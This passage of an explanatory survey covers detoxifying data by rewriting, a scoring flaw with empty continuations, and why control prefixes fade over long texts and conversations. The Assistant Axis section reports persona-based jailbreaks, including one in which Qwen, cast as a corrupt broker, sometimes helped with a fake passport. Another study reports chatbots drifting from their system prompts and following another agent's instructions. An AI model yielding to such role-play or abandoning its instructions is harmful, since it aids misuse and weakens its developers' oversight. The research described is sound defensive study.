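1. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters receives the toxic text and an instruction to rewrite it acceptably.
2. Before each token, the program compares this model's probabilities with those of a small model trained on hate speech. It lowers the scores of the tokens that the small model favours most. The more the two models disagree, the more tokens it lowers and the further it lowers them.
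3. The program produces 18 versions at different temperatures. It keeps the one with the best combination of a low score from the classifier Detoxify and a meaning close to the original.

They then fine-tuned existing models on 640 rewritten texts and tested them on ToxiGen, generating 25 continuations per prompt and scoring these with Detoxify. The last two columns show accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After | MMLU before | After |
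|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.18 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 7.5 | 18.4 | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 39.3% | 35.1% |

The best rival method lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity only to 0.42. Toxicity also fell on prompts about disabled people, a group the rewritten texts did not cover. But the study used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to score the results, and the models' text became more repetitive.

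Shao and colleagues present their method as a way to clean pretraining data, but all these models had originally been trained on toxic text. The experiment is closer to the further training on non-toxic text that Gehman and colleagues tried in 2020. It also did not include a model trained on data with the toxic texts deleted, so it cannot show that rewriting is better than deletion.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares rewriting toxic sentences with deleting them, using very small models trained from scratch. About 3.4% of the sentences in its training data were toxic or hateful. Rewriting them with a large Llama model slightly improved performance but barely reduced the models' bias. Deleting them reduced bias significantly but slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so at least part of the reduction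 came from removing toxic sentences in particular. The study measured bias rather than toxicity, and its results may not hold for larger models.

Some of the rewrites by Shao and colleagues suggest why rewriting might leave bias in place. One replaced a slur for Jewish people with "the Jews" but kept the claim that they have taken control. Another changed a wish to stab the members of a Muslim family into a wish to "intervene harshly". A method that preserves meaning can also preserve prejudice, and a classifier that responds mainly to rude words will not detect it.

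### Empty continuations

After training on the rewritten texts, GPT2-XL wrote shorter continuations. On prompts about the groups covered in training, they averaged 16.4 tokens, down from 17.9. Of 63,625 continuations, 1,073 were empty, up from 723, and 4,713 had 1 to 10 tokens, up from 2,182.

A continuation is empty when the first token the model picks is the end-of-text token. This is not always a fault, because many ToxiGen prompts are complete sentences. But an empty continuation counts as non-toxic because it gives the classifier nothing to flag, so a model that never wrote anything would have a perfect score. With 25 continuations per prompt, each empty one gives the model one fewer chance to produce text the classifier flags.

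The flaw probably explains little of the improvement in this experiment. There were 2,881 more empty or very short continuations than before, or 4.5% of the total. Even if all of them were harmless only because they were short, they would have lowered the toxicity probability from 0.54 to about 0.52, far from the measured 0.18. This estimate assumes that they replaced the same share of toxic texts as of harmless ones, and that every prompt carried the same risk. The effect would be larger if the model stopped early mainly where it would otherwise have written something toxic, and Shao and colleagues do not report toxicity by length. Researchers could avoid the problem by requiring a minimum length, or by reporting the number of empty continuations with every toxicity score.

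### Filtering in 2026

Developers still filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable material before training and adding separate safety training afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering works against some unwanted abilities and can make models with public weights harder to tamper with, but notes that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) considers filtering the safer choice while safeguards added after training remain weak. That argument concerns dangerous knowledge, which users may be unable to get elsewhere. Filtering out insults protects less, because insults are common knowledge.

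Filtering can also target individual tokens instead of whole documents. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than an untreated model and up to three times less than DPO.

The strongest evidence against filtering at larger scale comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which finds that large models trained for long enough tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from it. However, the paper studied quality filters, not toxicity filters.

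## 2022 to 2026: why control fades over long texts and conversations

In most of the tests described so far, researchers generated only 20 to 50 tokens, a sentence or two, and judged the result as a whole. Longer tests show that a requested sentiment, topic or style often fades as the text grows, and current chatbots still drift from a requested manner over many turns. One explanation is attention dilution, in which a fixed control prefix receives a smaller share of attention as the text gets longer. This dilution does occur, but it probably accounts for only part of the fading.

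### The second half of a text

In *LaPA2*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on texts of up to 512 tokens, or nearly 400 words. One method, Air-Decoding, chooses each word by comparing two copies of GPT-2 with opposite control prefixes, which for sentiment were "Very positive:" and "Very negative:". The researchers split Air-Decoding's texts in half and used a classifier to judge whether each half had the requested attribute.

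| Attribute | Length in tokens | First half | Second half | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 256 | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| Sentiment | 512 | 92% | 75% | 89% |
| Topic | 256 | 93% | 86% | 87% |
| Topic | 512 | 88% | 75% | 81% |

The score for the whole text misses much of the loss. At 512 tokens, the sentiment score was 89%, although only 75% of the second halves had the requested sentiment. If the requests were evenly split between positive and negative, text with no control would score 50%, so a fall from 92% to 75% would remove about 40% of the method's effect.

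### How dilution works

For each new token, a transformer computes an attention logit for every earlier position, and softmax turns these logits into weights that add up to one. The prefix stays the same length while the text grows, so it competes with more and more tokens for the same total. If every position attracts equal attention, a prefix of m tokens in a text of n tokens (counting the prefix, the prompt and the continuation) receives

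share = m / n

A five-token prefix gets 7.8% of the attention at 64 tokens and 1.0% at 512.

Real attention is uneven, but the decay also holds under a weaker assumption. Suppose the average weight of a prefix token is never more than C times that of the other tokens, however long the text gets. Then

share ≤ C × m / (C × m + n − m)

and for long texts this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If a prefix token always attracts ten times as much attention as the average token elsewhere, the share of a five-token prefix falls from 46% at 64 tokens to 9% at 512. The decay would stop only if the model favoured the prefix ever more strongly as the text grew. When Yang and colleagues measured attention to the prefix during generation, it closely followed a 1/n curve.

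### Giving the prefix more attention

Their correction adds α × log(n/m) to the attention logit of every prefix token, in all layers and heads. This multiplies the weight of each prefix token by (n/m)^α before softmax rescales the weights, so with otherwise equal attention the prefix receives

share = (n/m)^α × m / ((n/m)^α × m + n − m)

| α | Share at 64 tokens | Share at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
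| 0 (no correction) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 9% |
| 1 | 52% | 50% |
| 2 | 93% | 99% |

With α = 0.5, the value used in all the GPT-2 experiments, the share still falls, but more slowly. The correction needs no training and no extra runs of the model. The next table shows sentiment accuracy for three methods on GPT-2 Medium, with perplexity at 512 tokens. The "contrastive prefixes" method trains the prefixes for opposite attributes together.

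| Method | Accuracy, 64 tokens | Corrected | Accuracy, 512 tokens | Corrected | Perplexity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix alone | 67.5% | 72.5% | 64.6% | 73.3% | 24 | 36 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 83.7% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 82.7% | 22 | 32 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.1% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 94.3% | 22 | 34 |

The gains were larger for longer texts, as expected if the correction counteracts dilution. Perplexity rose by about half, but three human raters found the corrected texts about as fluent as the uncorrected ones. They also thought the corrected texts fitted the request slightly better, by 0.22 points for sentiment and 0.24 for topic on a five-point scale.

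On Llama 2 and Pythia models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the correction lowered average toxicity in every test, but by at most 4.2 points out of 100. It could also raise perplexity sharply, from 10.5 to 28.4 at 512 tokens on the largest Llama with a plain "Very nontoxic:" prefix.

Some of these gains have little to do with dilution of the prefix. For Air-Decoding, Yang and colleagues also boosted attention to the prompt in the plain GPT-2 whose probabilities the method adjusts. At 256 tokens, boosting attention to the prefix alone raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 95.4%, with no increase in perplexity. Adding the boost to the prompt, which cannot repair the dilution of the prefix, raised accuracy to 98.1% and caused the whole increase in perplexity.

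For the prefix alone, a boost of fixed size reached 79.1% at 256 tokens, compared with 76.9% for the length-aware boost. The fixed boost had somewhat higher perplexity. So part of the benefit comes from stronger control, which would help at any length. Too much control leads to attribute collapse. When the researchers made the boost proportional to length, Air-Decoding's perplexity reached 377.

### Earlier remedies that needed training

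Before researchers measured attention, Carlsson, Öhman and colleagues (2022) had noted in *Fine-Grained Controllable Text Generation Using Non-Residual Prompting* that an instruction has less influence the further it is from the next word. To counter this, they trained a second copy of GPT-2 Large to read the instruction and produce keys and values that work equally well at any distance. The main model uses them each time it predicts a token, but does not store their effect in its representation of the text.

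They tested the method on including requested words, not on controlling sentiment. After a context of three sentences, an ordinary prompted GPT-2 used 57% of the requested words in its next 32 tokens, and their method used 97%. But human raters found its text less sensible (69 against 81 out of 100), and training the final model took about 400 GPU hours. The model still divides its attention between the instruction and the text, so in principle the method removes the effect of distance but not of dilution.

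Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Text Generation with Residual Memory Transformer*, avoided dilution by training a small network to run beside GPT-2 Large and adjust its predictions. One of the small network's attention layers attends only to the instruction, so the weights on the instruction always add up to one, however long the text is. The combined system used 93% of the requested words without a context and 92% with one. ChatGPT, prompted in the ordinary way, fell from 90% to 82%. Pretraining the small network took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

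### Other reasons for the fade

As a text grows, attention to the prefix falls and control weakens. Boosting that attention strengthens control, but this does not show that the falling attention caused the loss, because amplifying the instruction would probably strengthen control whatever had weakened it.

The timing does not fit well either. If attention were spread equally across tokens, the prefix would lose three-quarters of its share between 64 and 256 tokens, yet at 256 tokens the second halves still had the right sentiment 92% of the time. Most of the loss of control came later, when the prefix's share would already have been small. Control may fail only when that share falls below some threshold, but the experiments do not test for one.

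Another explanation is that the model's own words become context for what it writes next. Suppose each sentence has a 3% risk of turning a positive text negative, and a text that has turned stays negative. After 10 sentences, 26% of texts will have turned, and after 20 sentences, 46%, even though the control has not weakened.

Some results in *LaPA2* are consistent with this. FreeCtrl, which adjusts activations inside the model and has no prefix to dilute, kept to the requested topic 74% of the time at 64 tokens and 63% at 512, though its sentiment accuracy rose from 95% to 98%. Palette, which does use a written prefix, had an average toxicity of 22 at 64 tokens on Pythia and 43 at 512. Setting α = 2, which should give the prefix most of the attention at both lengths, lowered each figure by only three points, so toxicity still rose with length. Palette's text on Pythia was unusually repetitive,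 so this case may not be typical. With the "Very nontoxic:" prefix, toxicity hardly changed with length on any of the three models, although Yang and colleagues saw attention to the prefix fall.

### Two chatbots talking to each other

In a conversation, the other speaker's words also become context. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured how long a chatbot follows its system prompt, using two copies of the same model:

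1. Each copy receives a different system prompt from a set of 100. One might have to reply in French, and the other to be very happy and always respond with joy.
2. The copies talk for eight rounds, each receiving the other's replies as if they came from a user.
3. For each round, the researchers go back and replace the message to the tested copy with a fixed question, then score the answer with a short program. The happy chatbot, for example, has to describe its most disappointing experience, and a sentiment scorer rates the reply.

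The question about disappointment makes the requested tone harder to maintain, much like the negative prompts in the DExperts test. The fixed questions also make the rounds comparable, since a harder subject can't be the reason a later answer scores worse.

Over 200 conversations, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. It also began to follow the instructions given to the copy of itself it was talking to, which it had never seen, apparently by imitating that copy's replies. GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its adherence still fell by about 10%. Dilution alone would weaken the original instructions but wouldn't make the model follow new ones, so imitation must be part of the explanation.

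Li and colleagues found that attention to the system prompt fell over the conversation. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it stayed nearly level while the chatbot was writing and dropped sharply between turns. They proved, for a simplified transformer, that a model's own tokens stay close to the system prompt in the space of its representations, while tokens from another speaker can spread in new directions. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, saw attention fall steadily within a single continuation, including on a Llama 2 of the same size. The results may differ because the plot by Li and colleagues shows just one attention head out of about 1,000. Li and colleagues report that falling attention and drift occur together, and they hypothesize that the first causes the second.

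Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's total share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1 and scales down the rest to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. *LaPA2* later proposed nearly the same correction. If attention were spread equally over all tokens, split-softmax with k = 0.5 would give a five-token prefix 28% of the attention at 64 tokens and 10% at 512, close to the 23% and 9% above.

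Stronger settings kept the chatbot closer to its instructions but lowered its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Li and colleagues therefore compared methods at an equal loss of accuracy. Split-softmax matched or beat repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, except late in the conversation, when repetition worked better. Amplifying the difference the system prompt makes, the same idea as in PREADD, worked very well in the first round but then became less effective.

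### Drift without an instruction

A chatbot can also drift from the manner its developers trained into it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study partly by Anthropic researchers, looked for this manner in the activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. The difference between a model's average activations as itself and in the roles gave a direction, the Assistant Axis. The usual chatbot lies near one end of this axis, and pushing a model far towards the other end often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

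The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The tested models moved little along the axis when they helped with code or writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The models had no system prompt, so declining attention to one cannot explain the movement.

The main influence on where a reply fell on the axis was the user's latest message, not the length of the conversation. That message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. The model moved away from its usual manner when users made emotional confessions or demanded that it describe its inner experience, and kept to that manner when they asked technical questions or wanted practical instructions. In one conversation,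 the user told Qwen to play a corrupt information broker. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the usual range, and in half of the repeated runs it refused to help with a fake passport. The same pull towards the default could explain why chatbots asked to be sarcastic or cold gradually returned to their usual manner.

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

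new activations = h + v × max(τ − h·v, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the position along the axis, and τ is the minimum allowed position. If τ is 5 and a reply is at 2, the program adds 3v. If the reply is at 6, the program changes nothing, whereas an ordinary steering vector would push it further. Capping several layers cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

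Capping preserves the model's default manner, so it may hinder a novelist who wants a very different voice. The study also used simulated users, and none of its three models was among the most advanced of its time.

### Current models over many turns

Newer models still drift. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models keep to realistic constraints, such as a style or a format, over 50 turns. Accuracy fell even when the only constraint was set in the first turn. When users added or replaced constraints at random points, accuracy fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. Accuracy also fell for the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

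Some changes of tone are responses to new instructions. *Drift No More?* (2025) tells a model to write in a formal academic tone, then asks it to be slightly more conversational, to add a personal anecdote and, in later turns, to be even more informal. A model that becomes less formal is drifting from the first instruction but following the latest one, so a benchmark needs a rule for which instruction to score against.

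The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that when a model has many requirements to meet, repeating them at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90% to 100%. In long conversations a reminder helps less. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated how strongly the symptoms showed in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38% compared with no intervention, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%. Each message applied to only one reply, so the experiment does not show how well constant repetition would work.

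A third kind of message reduced drift by 87%. For this message, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a short instruction about whatever had changed. This shows that specific corrections help, but the figure overstates how much, because the model that wrote the instructions saw ratings from the same judges and questionnaire that measured the result. Using the ratings to decide when to send the standard messages brought no clear benefit over sending them on a fixed schedule.
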